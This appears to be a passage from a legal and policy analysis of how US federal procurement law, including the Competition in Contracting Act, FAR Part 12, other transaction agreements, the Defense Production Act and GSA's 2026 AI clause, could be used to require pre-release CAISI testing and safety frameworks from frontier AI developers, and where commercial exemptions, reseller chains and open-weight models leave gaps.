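The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 is the most likely obstacle. It requires agencies to seek full and open competition, and lets them include restrictive terms only as far as necessary to meet their needs or as the law authorises. A bidder who thinks a term goes too far can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which asks whether the agency reasonably needs it. An executive order based only on the Procurement Act probably doesn't count as legal authorisation, because orders under that Act must be consistent with the competition rules.

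Supporters of the testing condition tend to overlook that an agency buying a tool to summarise case files has no obvious need to know whether the model could help build a biological weapon, because its staff won't ask it to. Cyber tests are easier to justify, since the model will read the agency's files and may run inside its network. A drafter could therefore ask every agency to require the cyber part of CAISI's tests and limit the biological part to agencies with a security or health mission, though CAISI might test everything at once.

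The framework condition has a bigger problem because its main purpose is to control models that no agency is buying. The government as a whole has an interest in those models, but the competition statute concerns the needs of the agency making the purchase.

A condition can also conflict with a statute unrelated to purchasing. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), because federal labor law allows employers to hire permanent replacements. The court did not overrule *Kahn*, but it held that the government was acting as a regulator, not as an ordinary customer, when it used its contracts to set labor policy for thousands of companies.

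No federal statute gives developers a comparable right to release a model without review, so *Reich* poses little threat to either condition today. That could change if Congress passed the AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill on CAISI's duties, with language expressly making cooperation voluntary. A company that lost a contract for refusing to cooperate could then argue that Congress had given it the choice.

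The government could reply with another part of *Kahn*. The statute behind Carter's wage and price council stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory controls. The D.C. Circuit held that refusing to buy from a company does not make a standard mandatory, because no one has a right to a government contract. In any case, the President relied on a different statute for the contract condition. The June 2026 order on frontier AI contains a similar sentence about mandatory licensing, and officials could interpret it the same way.

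A president should also be careful about copying bills that Congress did not pass. The Congressional Research Service noted that a 2011 draft order on contractors' political spending raised extra questions because it resembled legislation that Congress had considered but not enacted. If S. 5601, the Senate bill on reporting by the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, expires in January and the White House then issues its text as an order, a challenger will point out the resemblance.

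### Premise 4: the right procedure

The general statute on federal rulemaking exempts contracts from its public comment requirements, so Congress wrote separate requirements for purchasing. Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, the government must publish a purchasing policy for comment at least 60 days before it takes effect if the policy has a significant effect outside the agency or imposes a significant cost on contractors. Officials can waive this waiting period in urgent and compelling circumstances, but the policy is then temporary while they take comments.

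A class deviation is faster because the agency adopts the new text without amending the FAR. For example, the President signed the DEI order on 26 March 2026, and on 17 April the FAR Council told agencies to adopt a new clause through deviations. Agencies had to do so within days, with no chance for the public to comment, and had to make every effort to add the clause to existing contracts by 24 July.

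In June a coalition of states sued over this procedure in *Maryland v. Hegseth*. Their arguments, described in The National Law Review's *Federal Contractor DEI Ban Under Fire Again* (2026), would apply almost unchanged to a safety clause that agencies adopted the same way. The states argue that the government skipped the 60 days without a valid waiver. They also argue that the FAR allows deviations only for the specific needs of an individual agency, not to carry out a government-wide policy, and that the FAR Council had no power to order agencies to deviate. Finally, they cite the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires public comment and White House approval before agencies impose new reporting duties.

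Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO* reports that the government has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the order falls within well-settled law. The court does not appear to have ruled. If the states win, the court could cancel the deviations for every contractor, and a later administration would be reluctant to use deviations for safety testing. In October, a judge in the same court refused to suspend the FAR Council's memorandum in a separate case but did not decide the plaintiffs' procedural claims.

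The problem affects both safety conditions, but the government could avoid it simply by putting them out for public comment first. GSA did this with its AI clause in June, four months before making it mandatory. Doing the same for a safety order would take perhaps four months longer than the DEI clause did. The framework condition would probably also need White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, since it makes companies publish information.

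### Premise 5: the Constitution

The government can choose what to pay for, but it can't always use its money to control what recipients say outside the work it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a rule that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, partly because the organisations remained free to do so outside the project. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they took federal money to fight HIV. That rule made the groups profess a belief as their own, so it also limited what they could say outside the project.

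The testing condition hardly involves speech, because a developer gives officials access to a product and says nothing in public. A company might have a constitutional claim if officials used the test as a pretext to punish it for its opinions, which is one of the concerns in the litigation over Anthropic's exclusion. But that claim would challenge how officials applied the condition rather than the condition itself.

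The framework condition makes a company publish its views on which risks are catastrophic and what it should do about them. Courts generally let the government require sellers to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their own products. A list of the tests a developer runs probably qualifies, but a statement about how much risk of mass death is acceptable might not. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports would reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. The requirement that developers follow their frameworks is legally safer because it regulates conduct rather than speech.

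The DEI cases are the most recent guide to how courts treat such conditions. A 2025 order required contractors and grant recipients to certify that they had no DEI programs that broke federal anti-discrimination law. In April 2025 a judge in Chicago stopped the Labor Department from enforcing the certification (Insurance Journal, 2025), and the Seventh Circuit heard the appeal in January 2026. In February the Fourth Circuit ruled for the government in a different case, reasoning that the certification only required people to obey existing law, according to Pillsbury's *Fourth Circuit*. It also allowed the government "greater latitude for vagueness" when deciding what to fund, as quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Fourth Circuit Allows DEI-Related Executive Orders to Proceed* (2026). That would help an agency defend a clause with a loose term like "severe risk".

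But the Fourth Circuit considered the order as written, not its effect on a particular company. Companies could still challenge how the order is applied to them, but Ropes & Gray doubts in *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Executive Order Requiring Antidiscrimination* (2026) that this would help much. A company may have to sign the certification to get federal money, then defend its programs in a risky False Claims Act suit.

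The October ruling on the 2026 order is a bigger problem for the framework condition. Judge Adam Abelson declined to block the order, largely because he read it narrowly. He held that the clause covers only work under the contract that contains it, and that enforcing it over speech or conduct outside the contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation", as quoted in The National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’* (2026). The plaintiffs dropped their case two weeks later, citing this narrow reading among their reasons. The ruling is one district judge's opinion, and he was considering political speech, not the security of model weights. Even so, the government could not defend a framework condition by promising to enforce it only for work under the contract, because the condition is meant to cover conduct outside it.

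### Why the framework condition is weaker, and how to repair it

Most of the framework condition's difficulties arise because the government is not buying the models it most wants to control. That makes it harder to tie the condition to the government's purchasing authority, show savings, prove an agency needs it, and keep it within the limits of the contract. The testing condition avoids nearly all of these problems because all its requirements concern a product being offered to the government.

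A drafter could narrow the framework condition in several ways, and each has a cost.

The government could limit the clause to the models it buys and the systems that protect them. Some of the protection would extend to unreleased models, but the clause would not cover the developer's internal use of a more capable model, which poses many of the worst risks.

Agencies could ask for a copy of the framework instead of requiring the company to publish it. This would weaken the free speech objection, but outsiders could not read the framework or notice when the company loosened it, unless a state law already made it public.

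The condition could instead require developers to certify that they comply with the safety framework laws that already apply to them, such as California's. This would closely resemble the certification that the Fourth Circuit allowed. It would add no new safety duty, though a false certification could cost a company far more than California's $1 million fine. Those state laws might face constitutional challenges, and if courts struck them down, the condition would fail too.

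A president who wants a condition to survive in court would probably do best to begin by requiring testing and leave the company-wide safety framework to Congress.

### What agencies can do without a presidential order

Agencies have their own statutory power to decide what they need and to write contract terms. A contracting officer who wants a tested model can therefore take the informal route that Tillipman describes and write the requirement into a single solicitation, without settling the argument over the Procurement Act. A single solicitation is also much less likely than a government-wide policy to trigger the 60-day rule.

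The vaccine cases suggest a limit to this. The Eleventh Circuit held that agencies' authority to set contract terms did not by itself show that Congress had contemplated a general vaccination mandate, according to Schwabe's *Eleventh Circuit Declares Federal Contractor COVID-19 Mandate Beyond President's Authority*. The court objected to basing "every procurement decision" on the health of contractors' workers, according to JD Supra's *The Contractor Vaccine Mandate Is Back*. An agency is in a much stronger position if it explains why a particular purchase needs a tested model than if it puts the same requirement in every contract.

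Suppose the Department of Homeland Security is buying a model to search for flaws in its own software. To justify requiring safety testing, it could write that the model will have access to sensitive code, that its staff can't assess the model's cyber capabilities, and that five developers already have CAISI agreements. The Government Accountability Office would probably accept that. If the department also wanted to require a safety framework, it would do better to ask bidders how they will control the risks of the model on offer, and to give credit for answers that include a good framework.

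A company can also agree to terms the government could not force it to accept. Many of the objections above matter only if a company resists, and a developer that signs a clause without protest will find that clause harder to challenge later. Officials should not rely on this too much, because a rival or a trade association may still object.

### What the Defense Production Act could add

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers that apply even to companies that don't want federal contracts. The President can require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defense, and can collect information about industries important to national defense.

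President Biden used the information power in his October 2023 order on AI. The order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their red-team test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports.

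This power could fill a gap in the contract proposals, because a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which has little to sell, could ignore a purchasing condition but not a lawful demand for information. Officials could ask for its safety framework, test results and a list of recent incidents, but they could not use the power to stop a release or require better safeguards. Critics of Biden's order argued that Congress meant the power for studying the defense industry, not for permanently supervising a technology, and no court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

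The power to prioritise orders would be less useful. It is meant to get goods to the government quickly, and Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its regular terms don't include pre-release testing.

A third provision gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements with government approval. Developers could use it to agree on common tests, or on not releasing a model until the tests were complete, but only if they were willing to participate. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so a testing scheme that depended on them could lapse too.

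## Commercial purchases and other transaction agreements as ways around the conditions

Even a safety condition that withstands every legal challenge could miss most of the AI that agencies buy. Agencies usually buy frontier models as commercial products or services, and since the 1990s Congress has tried to keep government-specific terms out of those purchases. The Pentagon has also bought access to frontier models through other transaction agreements, which the FAR does not cover.

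### Why a chatbot subscription counts as commercial

Under the FAR, a commercial product is broadly one of a type that private organisations or the general public customarily use, and that a company has sold, licensed or offered to the public. A commercial service is one that companies sell competitively and in substantial quantities at catalogue or market prices. Chatbot subscriptions and access through an API, the interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, both qualify because developers sell much the same products to banks and law firms.

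The definition also covers a product not yet on sale if it evolved from a commercial one and will reach the market in time for delivery, so an agency could order an unreleased model as a commercial product. The rewritten FAR chapter on commercial purchases (Part 12, published online as *FAR Overhaul*) also lets agency heads treat anything they buy to defend against a cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack as commercial. A model built for cyber defense, which advocates would particularly want tested, could therefore fall under the lighter rules even if nobody else could buy it.

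Part 12 also requires agencies to buy commercial products when those meet their needs, and to look first to existing government-wide contracts such as GSA's catalogue.

### Which clauses a commercial contract can contain

Before 2025, the FAR told contracting officers to limit commercial contracts, as far as practicable, to clauses that implemented a law or executive order and clauses consistent with customary commercial practice. The 2025 rewrite replaced that principle with a list, and contracting officers may not add other clauses without a deviation unless an agency supplement directs them to. The rewrite also cut the number of provisions and clauses in Part 12 from 154 to 108, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*.

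The list does not include a clause requiring CAISI access. Contracting officers may tailor the standard commercial terms to reflect customary practice. Developers often publish system cards, so a clause asking for one would look customary. A clause requiring government testing would be harder to justify this way, because the largest developers agree to such testing with CAISI and ordinary customers don't ask for it.

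Other parts of the text would help a developer resist the conditions. Agencies should generally buy software under the licenses that companies offer the public, without demanding technical information that companies don't customarily provide. They must also rely on the seller to test whether a commercial service meets the contract. This rule doesn't forbid a government test for dangerous capabilities, but a developer could cite it as a sign that outside testing is unusual.

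The list mainly restricts contract clauses, so an agency could still make CAISI access an eligibility requirement or an evaluation factor. Neither would cover later versions of the model.

A president could probably add a safety clause to the list of required clauses quickly by executive order. Seven of the clauses on the list come from executive orders, including the DEI clause from the March 2026 order. The FAR Council intends to recommend rescinding older orders that conflict with its aim of simplifying purchasing, so a safety clause added this way could be an early target.

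### How a new law can drop out

Congress could pass a safety condition and still fail to cover commercial purchases. Under section 1906 of title 41, *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services*, the FAR Council must exempt commercial purchases from purchasing laws enacted after 13 October 1994 unless it determines in writing that the exemption would not be in the government's best interest. If the Council does neither, anyone, including a developer, can petition for the exemption. The head of OMB's procurement policy office must then grant it unless the Council makes its determination within 60 days. Section 1907 has a similar rule for off-the-shelf items, which companies sell to the government unmodified.

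Suppose Congress enacted this sentence: "No agency may award a contract for a frontier model unless its developer gave CAISI access before release." By default, this requirement would not apply to commercial purchases, which probably include most purchases of frontier models.

A law avoids this if it carries civil or criminal penalties, or if it names the relevant section and states that it applies anyway. The Council has also kept many laws in force. The official *Inapplicable Laws* page has only 14 entries for commercial contracts and four for off-the-shelf items, and some remove only a certificate or a clause. But OMB and GSA officials sit on the Council, so an administration that disliked a safety condition would have a large say in whether the condition covered commercial purchases.

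### Changes in the 2026 act and the 2027 bills

The fiscal 2026 defense act reversed this approach for clauses specific to the Pentagon. The U.S. Code's *Relationship of other provisions of law to procurement of commercial products*, as amended by the act, requires the DFARS to list the defense clauses that may apply to commercial purchases, with separate lists for subcontracts and off-the-shelf items. If the department writes a clause under section 1513, the provision on AI security, it will have to list that clause before using it in ordinary commercial purchases. The department may list clauses based on laws, executive orders or its own purchasing policies, so a Secretary who wanted a safety clause could add one.

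Other sections push more purchases into the commercial category, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1822 makes it harder for officials to conclude that no commercial product is available. Section 1823 lets the department award follow-on production of any commercial product without a new competition if it chose the original supplier competitively. Earlier law allowed this only for innovative products. These changes may be slow to have an effect, since Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that some provisions must wait for new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer.

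The House bill for fiscal 2027 would speed up these reforms under section 877 and limit clauses under section 803. Field also lists two proposals on other transactions. Section 823 would require prototype projects to be chosen on performance, speed and fit with military needs, so officials who cared about a developer's safety record would have to present it as a performance issue. Section 817 would require public reporting of these transactions on the same terms as contracts, which would make missing safety terms easier to notice.

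### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement lets an agency and a company negotiate terms without following the FAR. Congress has given several agencies this authority, but the Defense Department uses it most. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* lets the department use these agreements for prototypes that would improve its equipment or the effectiveness of its personnel. The definition of "prototype" includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", which covers trying out a commercial chatbot on military paperwork.

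The project must also meet one of four conditions, and the easiest to meet is significant participation by a "nontraditional" defense contractor. Whether a company is nontraditional depends mainly on whether it has recently done defense work under the government's full cost accounting standards. Those standards generally don't apply to commercial sales, so even a large company can sell commercial software to the Pentagon for years and remain nontraditional. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) classifies Microsoft this way. Most frontier developers would probably qualify too.

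If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded, the department can move to production without another competition, even if the original request never mentioned production. A model could therefore go from pilot to wide military use without a FAR solicitation that might include a safety condition. The production award may be an other transaction agreement or a standard contract.

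Some controls remain:

- Officials must use competition as far as practicable.
- A senior official must justify in writing any prototype agreement expected to cost more than $100 million. Above $500 million, Congress must also get 30 days' notice.
- GAO can usually examine records when payments exceed $5 million, though a company without other recent agreements that allow audits may be exempt.
- Rules against leaking bid information and against improper job offers still apply.
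- It is still a crime to lie to federal officials, and the False Claims Act covers requests for federal money whether or not the agreement is a contract.

Federal agencies spent $18.4 billion through other transaction agreements in fiscal 2024, up $2.2 billion from the year before, according to GAO's *Governmentwide Contracting* (2025). Federal totals for contract spending exclude this money. The Pentagon used the agreements to spend over $16 billion on prototypes and about $2 billion on production. In March 2025 the Defense Secretary made them the default for much of the department's software buying, but GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their use by that December.

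The Pentagon's 2025 awards to four frontier developers were other transactions, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The prototype statute does not treat other transactions as contracts, so a safety law that mentioned only "contracts" might miss the largest known defense deals with these companies. S. 5601, the Senate bill on the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, would need a definition that makes clear whether it covers other transactions.

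### One model, four purchases

Suppose the government wants this clause to cover a single model, no matter how an agency gets it: "The contractor shall give CAISI access to each new version of the model before releasing it."

| Purchase | Would the clause bind the seller? | Authority for adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Order from GSA's catalogue | Only if GSA put it in the seller's Schedule contract or the seller accepted it in the order | GSA's supplement or a class deviation |
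| Commercial contract under the FAR | Only if it is on the Part 12 list, or the agency has a supplement or deviation | A statute, an executive order or the agency's own rules |
| Defense prototype agreement | Only if officials negotiated it | The prototype statute and the agreement itself |
| Free or one-dollar trial | Not by default | The FAR allows but does not require clauses in very small purchases; a free trial depends on what the seller will sign |

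Because GSA settles most of the catalogue's terms in advance, an agency can add few of its own. For example, GAO reported that officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy a disaster-planning tool quickly, but could not require the vendor to test the tool after award.

An ordinary commercial contract gives the agency more choice, but the agency still needs authority for the clause. If it commissions a custom model that does not count as commercial, the Part 12 list does not apply, and officials have much more freedom to write safety terms. However, the preference for commercial products makes such purchases harder to justify.

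No list stops officials from including the testing clause in a prototype agreement, but no rule requires them to include it. The Pentagon could require testing more easily than in a commercial contract by telling its negotiators to ask for it. It could also leave the clause out, and outsiders might not find out, because the U.S. Code shields certain information about these transactions from freedom-of-information requests for five years.

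Trials are the hardest purchases to cover with the conditions. In August 2025, GSA announced government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at promotional prices of a dollar or less per agency. If an agency buys through GSA's catalogue, the catalogue's terms apply whatever the price. If it buys directly, the sale falls below the micro-purchase limit, generally $15,000, and Part 12 requires no written clauses. Officials can often make these purchases with a government payment card and without comparing quotes.

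The FAR covers acquisitions made with appropriated funds, so a free trial may not count as a purchase. A department could use a frontier model free for a year on the developer's standard terms. By then its staff would rely on the model, and officials would have less power to insist on a safety clause.

Price is also a poor measure of how widely an agency uses a model. S. 5601 covers contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI business, so a developer that provided its model to every service member for a dollar could stay below the threshold.

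### Whether the exemptions are worth their cost

Supporters of these exemptions argue that government terms drive away the companies with the best technology. GAO has found that firms new to defense work complain about intellectual property rights, slow awards and having to set up special accounting systems. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a FAR contract can take two years to award, and that what they are buying is no longer innovative by then.

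Critics argue that the exemptions remove oversight where it matters most. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* reports that analysts have warned about weaker oversight and exemption from laws that protect taxpayers. The problem is worse for AI safety because the most capable models are commercial products, so an exemption for commercial products leaves out nearly everything a condition on frontier models was meant to cover.

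The evidence that exemptions attract new firms is thin. The Pentagon lacks overall data on how much nontraditional contractors take part in other transaction agreements. Ten vendors received about 57% of the money awarded through them between 2021 and 2024. Only two of the ten were nontraditional contractors. Four were traditional defense contractors, and four were organisations that manage groups of companies and pass most of the money on, some of it to newer firms. Program officials also see limits to the agreements' flexibility. Ten of the 18 weapon programs GAO examined planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to see costs more clearly.

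None of the barriers that GAO lists is a safety test. The industry's better argument is that requirements accumulate. Each clause seems to add little burden alone, but Part 12 still grew to 154 provisions and clauses. That is a reason to choose one or two conditions carefully, but a weak reason to exempt frontier models from all of them.

### Drafting fixes

A statute can close most of these gaps by naming them:

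> Notwithstanding sections 1905, 1906 and 1907 of title 41 and section 3452 of title 10, this section applies to every contract, order and other transaction through which an agency obtains a frontier model, at any price, including zero. The Secretary of Defense shall include the required clause in each list under section 3452.

Section 1905 covers small purchases, and section 3452 contains the Pentagon's new lists. Adding a civil penalty to the statute would not replace the cross-reference to section 3452, because the civil-penalty exception appears only in the civilian sections. If a statute names section 3452, the Secretary must include its clauses on the lists for commercial contracts and subcontracts. The last sentence of the draft matters because that duty does not extend to the off-the-shelf list.

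Congress could apply a safety condition to other transaction agreements by adding a sentence to the prototype statute. The statute already has a similar sentence that treats these agreements as procurements for the purposes of the ethics rules.

The other approach is to bar agencies from using a frontier model unless its developer gave CAISI access to it before release. This would cover all four purchases, including the free trial, because it doesn't depend on a contract. The fiscal 2026 act's ban on DeepSeek already applies to use as well as purchase. Without new legislation, OMB could direct civilian agencies to adopt the rule. Agencies could check compliance when they authorise a system to operate, a step OMB already expects before they deploy AI.

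A use condition binds the agency, so the developer promises nothing. If the developer stopped giving CAISI access, the agency could only stop using the model. The condition would also not apply to contractors that use the model in their own offices for government work, unless the drafter covered them separately. An agency that turned the rule into a solicitation requirement could still face a bid protest.

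A use condition works well for testing, because an agency needs no promise from the seller to check whether CAISI had access. Incident reporting and a duty to follow a safety framework need the developer's agreement, so they would still require a contract term and a statute that extends it to commercial purchases and other transactions.

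## Developers behind resellers, and open-weight models agencies run themselves

Getting the developer's agreement can be difficult because the company that signs a federal AI contract often did not build the model. There may be several companies between it and the developer. When an agency downloads an open-weight model, there may be no seller.

### Where the contracts are

Suppose a reseller in GSA's catalogue sells an agency a tool for summarising case files. The reseller gets the tool from an integrator, the software company that built it. The tool sends each file to a language model on a cloud platform, which offers the model under an agreement with the model's developer.

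| Link | Usual agreement | Can the agency enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and reseller | Order under a GSA Schedule contract | Yes |
| Reseller and integrator | Subcontract or resale agreement | No |
| Integrator and cloud platform | The platform's standard terms | No |
| Cloud platform and developer | Distribution agreement | No |
| Agency and developer | Often none | There is nothing to enforce |

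Under a principle called privity, only the parties to a contract can normally enforce it or be bound by it. The agency therefore can't hold the developer to the reseller's promises. Agency staff may accept the developer's terms of use when they first log in, but the developer writes those terms to protect itself, and they are unlikely to include a promise about government testing.

Flowdown is the usual way to bind a developer that has no contract with the government. The government puts a clause in the main contract that requires the contractor to include the same terms in its subcontracts, and requires each subcontractor to do the same. If every company signs, the developer has agreed to the terms, but only with the cloud platform, not with the government.

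If a flowdown clause requires every company in the contract chain to report stolen model weights within 72 hours, and the developer hides a theft, the agency can end the reseller's contract even though the reseller did nothing wrong. The reseller can claim against the integrator, and the integrator against the platform. Only the platform can take action against the developer, and it may not want to sue a partner whose models it sells. Drafters could require each subcontract to give the government a right to enforce it, but the developer would have to agree to that too.

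Agencies sometimes deal directly with developers. The Pentagon made its 2025 agreements with four frontier developers this way, so it could have asked them for any of these promises.

### Three ways to reach the developer

The Energy Department's clause on unbiased AI applies to subcontractors at every tier. Passing terms down this way works best when suppliers depend on federal work. A firm that heat-treats aircraft brackets will usually accept the Pentagon's cybersecurity terms because it needs the orders. A frontier developer earns most of its money elsewhere and can refuse, which leaves every contractor above it unable to meet the requirement.

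GSA's September 2026 clause instead requires a contractor to pass the terms to a subcontractor only if the subcontractor handles government data. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and receives an agency's files, the terms apply to the developer. If a cloud platform runs the same model and the developer never sees the files, the terms apply to the platform and not the developer.

That rule is sensible for protecting data but poor for safety testing. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, quoted by Will, summarised the data approach as "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". But a model that can help with cyberattacks is equally dangerous whoever hosts it, and only the developer can give CAISI access before release, so the obligations for testing and safety frameworks have to fall on the developer.

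The third design puts the duty directly on the developer. Congress could do this by statute, or GSA could ask each developer to sign one short agreement before any contractor may sell agencies a product built on its models. FedRAMP works similarly, in that a cloud provider goes through approval once and many contractors can then build on its service. With a direct agreement, the government could hold the developer to its promises, and small contractors could rely on a signature they could not have obtained themselves. But if a large developer refused to sign, agencies would lose every product that uses its models, and the government would be under pressure to give in.

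### GSA's terms for suppliers, June and September

GSA's June draft would have applied the terms throughout the supply chain, including to companies that "may not be party to the prime contract" (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). By September, GSA had replaced much of that wording.

| | June 2026 draft | September 2026 clause |
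|---|---|---|
| Who receives the terms | Four roles, each with its own companion clause: "LLM Developer", "LLM System Operator", "LLM System Integrator" and "LLM Service Provider" | Subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, to the extent that each "collects, processes, stores, retains, trains on, fine-tunes on, or otherwise handles Government Data" |
| Vetting suppliers | "Exercise due diligence in selecting and overseeing" companies in the four roles | Best efforts to conduct due diligence when selecting and overseeing subcontractors |
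| Reporting breaches of the clause | Within 72 hours, "any known non-adherence" | Within 72 hours of actual knowledge of a material violation |
| Conflicting commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause still prevails |

Will presents "best efforts" as stricter than June's "due diligence", but the wording summarised in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* could also support the opposite reading. The June clause required the diligence itself, while the September clause requires best efforts to carry it out, so a contractor that tried hard and got no answers from a developer would have a better defense. The September clause still mentions the four roles without defining them, and it is unclear whether GSA will issue new companion clauses, according to Mondaq.

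The rule that the clause prevails over commercial terms applies only to conflicts between the government and its contractor. It can't change the developer's agreement with the cloud platform, because neither the agency nor the reseller is a party to that agreement.

Nvidia and Palantir both objected to the June draft. Nvidia, which publishes open models, said it would put duties on publishers that might never receive government data. It argued that publishers could not meet those duties, so the rule would shut their models out of federal contracts. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how a third party's system behaves. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, partly because it said GSA had no independent authority to make one for the whole government. Will reported in August that Microsoft shared the concern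 about third-party and open models.

Each complaint is reasonable, but if GSA had accepted both in full, no company would have been responsible for the model. GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument by tying the terms to data. It gave Palantir less, because the main contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the underlying model. None of the three companies has said publicly whether it is satisfied with the result. Microsoft declined to comment for *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), and Nvidia and Palantir did not respond.

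The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal contractors, asked for a safe harbor in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Contractors would not be liable for failing to comply because a model provider refused to change its standard terms or disclose proprietary information. This would be fair to small contractors, but a developer could then avoid any government requirement by refusing it. A safe harbor would work better if the contractor had to report the refusal and the agency could then stop using the model.

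### A small firm with a document tool

Mondaq illustrated the problem under GSA's March draft with the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through its GSA Schedule contract. The tool calls a large developer's API under terms that the company accepted by clicking a button and could not negotiate.

The September clause would apply to this sale because the language model is a material feature of the tool and the department's documents go directly into it. The firm must pass the terms down to the developer because the developer receives those documents.

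Without a special arrangement, the firm can get what the developer gives every customer, such as a system card, security certificates, notice before a model is retired, and perhaps an audit report. The September clause accepts these documents, along with attestations from subcontractors, as evidence that the firm vetted its supplier, according to Legal 500. The firm probably can't get 30 days' warning of a model change, prompt news of a security incident, or details of the training data. The clause has been loosened in one respect and now requires only a summary of the steps a system records when it reasons or retrieves documents, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

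The firm must still make some statements about a model it can't inspect. In June, GSA wanted contractors to certify within 30 days of award whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. In the September version, GSA asks them to disclose, after due diligence, any changes made to the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A firm could report that it had asked the developer and received no answer, but if it guessed, it could face a fraud claim.

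Now suppose the developer refuses to accept the flowdown terms. If the firm spends $300,000 a year on API calls (an illustrative figure), that is 0.06% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, and much less for the leading ones. The developer has little reason to negotiate, which leaves the firm with four options:

- Switch to a developer, or a cloud platform hosting a similar model, that accepts the terms.
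- Ask the contracting officer to change them.
- Sell the tool without the flowdown and risk a breach.
- Stop selling the tool to the government.

The phrase "best efforts" may not protect a company that takes the third option. It applies to vetting subcontractors, while the duty to pass the terms down appears to be separate and firm. A company that kept records of subcontractors' refusals might therefore have met the first requirement but broken the second.

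Some safety conditions would be easier for this firm to meet than others. If the department required a model whose developer gave CAISI access before release, the firm could not compel the developer to do that, but it could choose a qualifying model if CAISI published a list. A requirement to report stolen weights would be much harder to meet, because the firm would learn about a theft only if the developer told it. This is a good reason to apply testing conditions to the product and place reporting duties directly on the developer.

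### What GSA means by open

The September clause defines three kinds of open AI, as summarised in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors do not have to pass every term down to all three.

| GSA's term | What the public can get | Must contractors pass down terms on foreign origin and control? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | The architecture, weights, code, and the data used for training, validation and testing | No |
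| Open-weight model | The weights, but not the corresponding training code and data | Yes |
| Open-LLM component | Source code that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute | No |

The exception covers only terms about origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Other duties, such as protecting government data, still pass to any subcontractor that handles the data. The publisher of an open model rarely handles government data, so it will usually have no duties under any of the three definitions. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, had asked GSA for a similar exclusion for open-source and open-weight developers that do not host services.

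The distinction seems to matter most for hosts. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for an agency may have to meet the foreign-control terms, while one that runs a fully open model does not. GSA presumably reasons that outsiders can search a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering, which they can't do with weights alone. That is a real advantage, though finding a hidden flaw in a huge dataset would be difficult.

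These categories do not depend on what a model can do. A fully open model that could help someone build a biological weapon would face fewer restrictions than a harmless open-weight one. The White House testing framework would not cover that model either, because it applies only to closed models, although officials said in August that this could change as the technology advances.

### Who does the work when nobody sold the model

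When an agency downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the weights stay the same until the agency changes them. Test results from January therefore still apply in October, unless staff have connected the model to new tools. But the publisher has no obligation to the agency to fix the model, and it can't recall a flawed version from people who have already copied it.

Somebody still has to test the model, vouch for it, report incidents and fix problems. The government could assign those jobs in four ways.

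| | Agency tests | Host certifies | CAISI publishes results | Use barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Each agency | The host or a firm it pays | CAISI, once for all agencies | Nobody |
| Who certifies | Agency officials | The host | Nobody; agencies read the results | Suppliers confirm that products contain no barred model |
| Who reports incidents | The agency | The host, for its own systems | The agency or its host | The agency, if it finds a barred model |
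| Who patches | The agency | The host | The agency or its host | Nobody; the agency removes the model |
| Main weakness | Few agencies have the expertise | No help if the agency is its own host | CAISI's small budget | Agencies lose useful models |

Agencies should do some of the testing themselves, because only they know how they will use the model. CAISI is better placed to test whether the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. A host can certify that it will secure its servers, install software updates and report break-ins. Its certificate should not cover how the publisher trained the model, because the host knows little more about that than the agency does.

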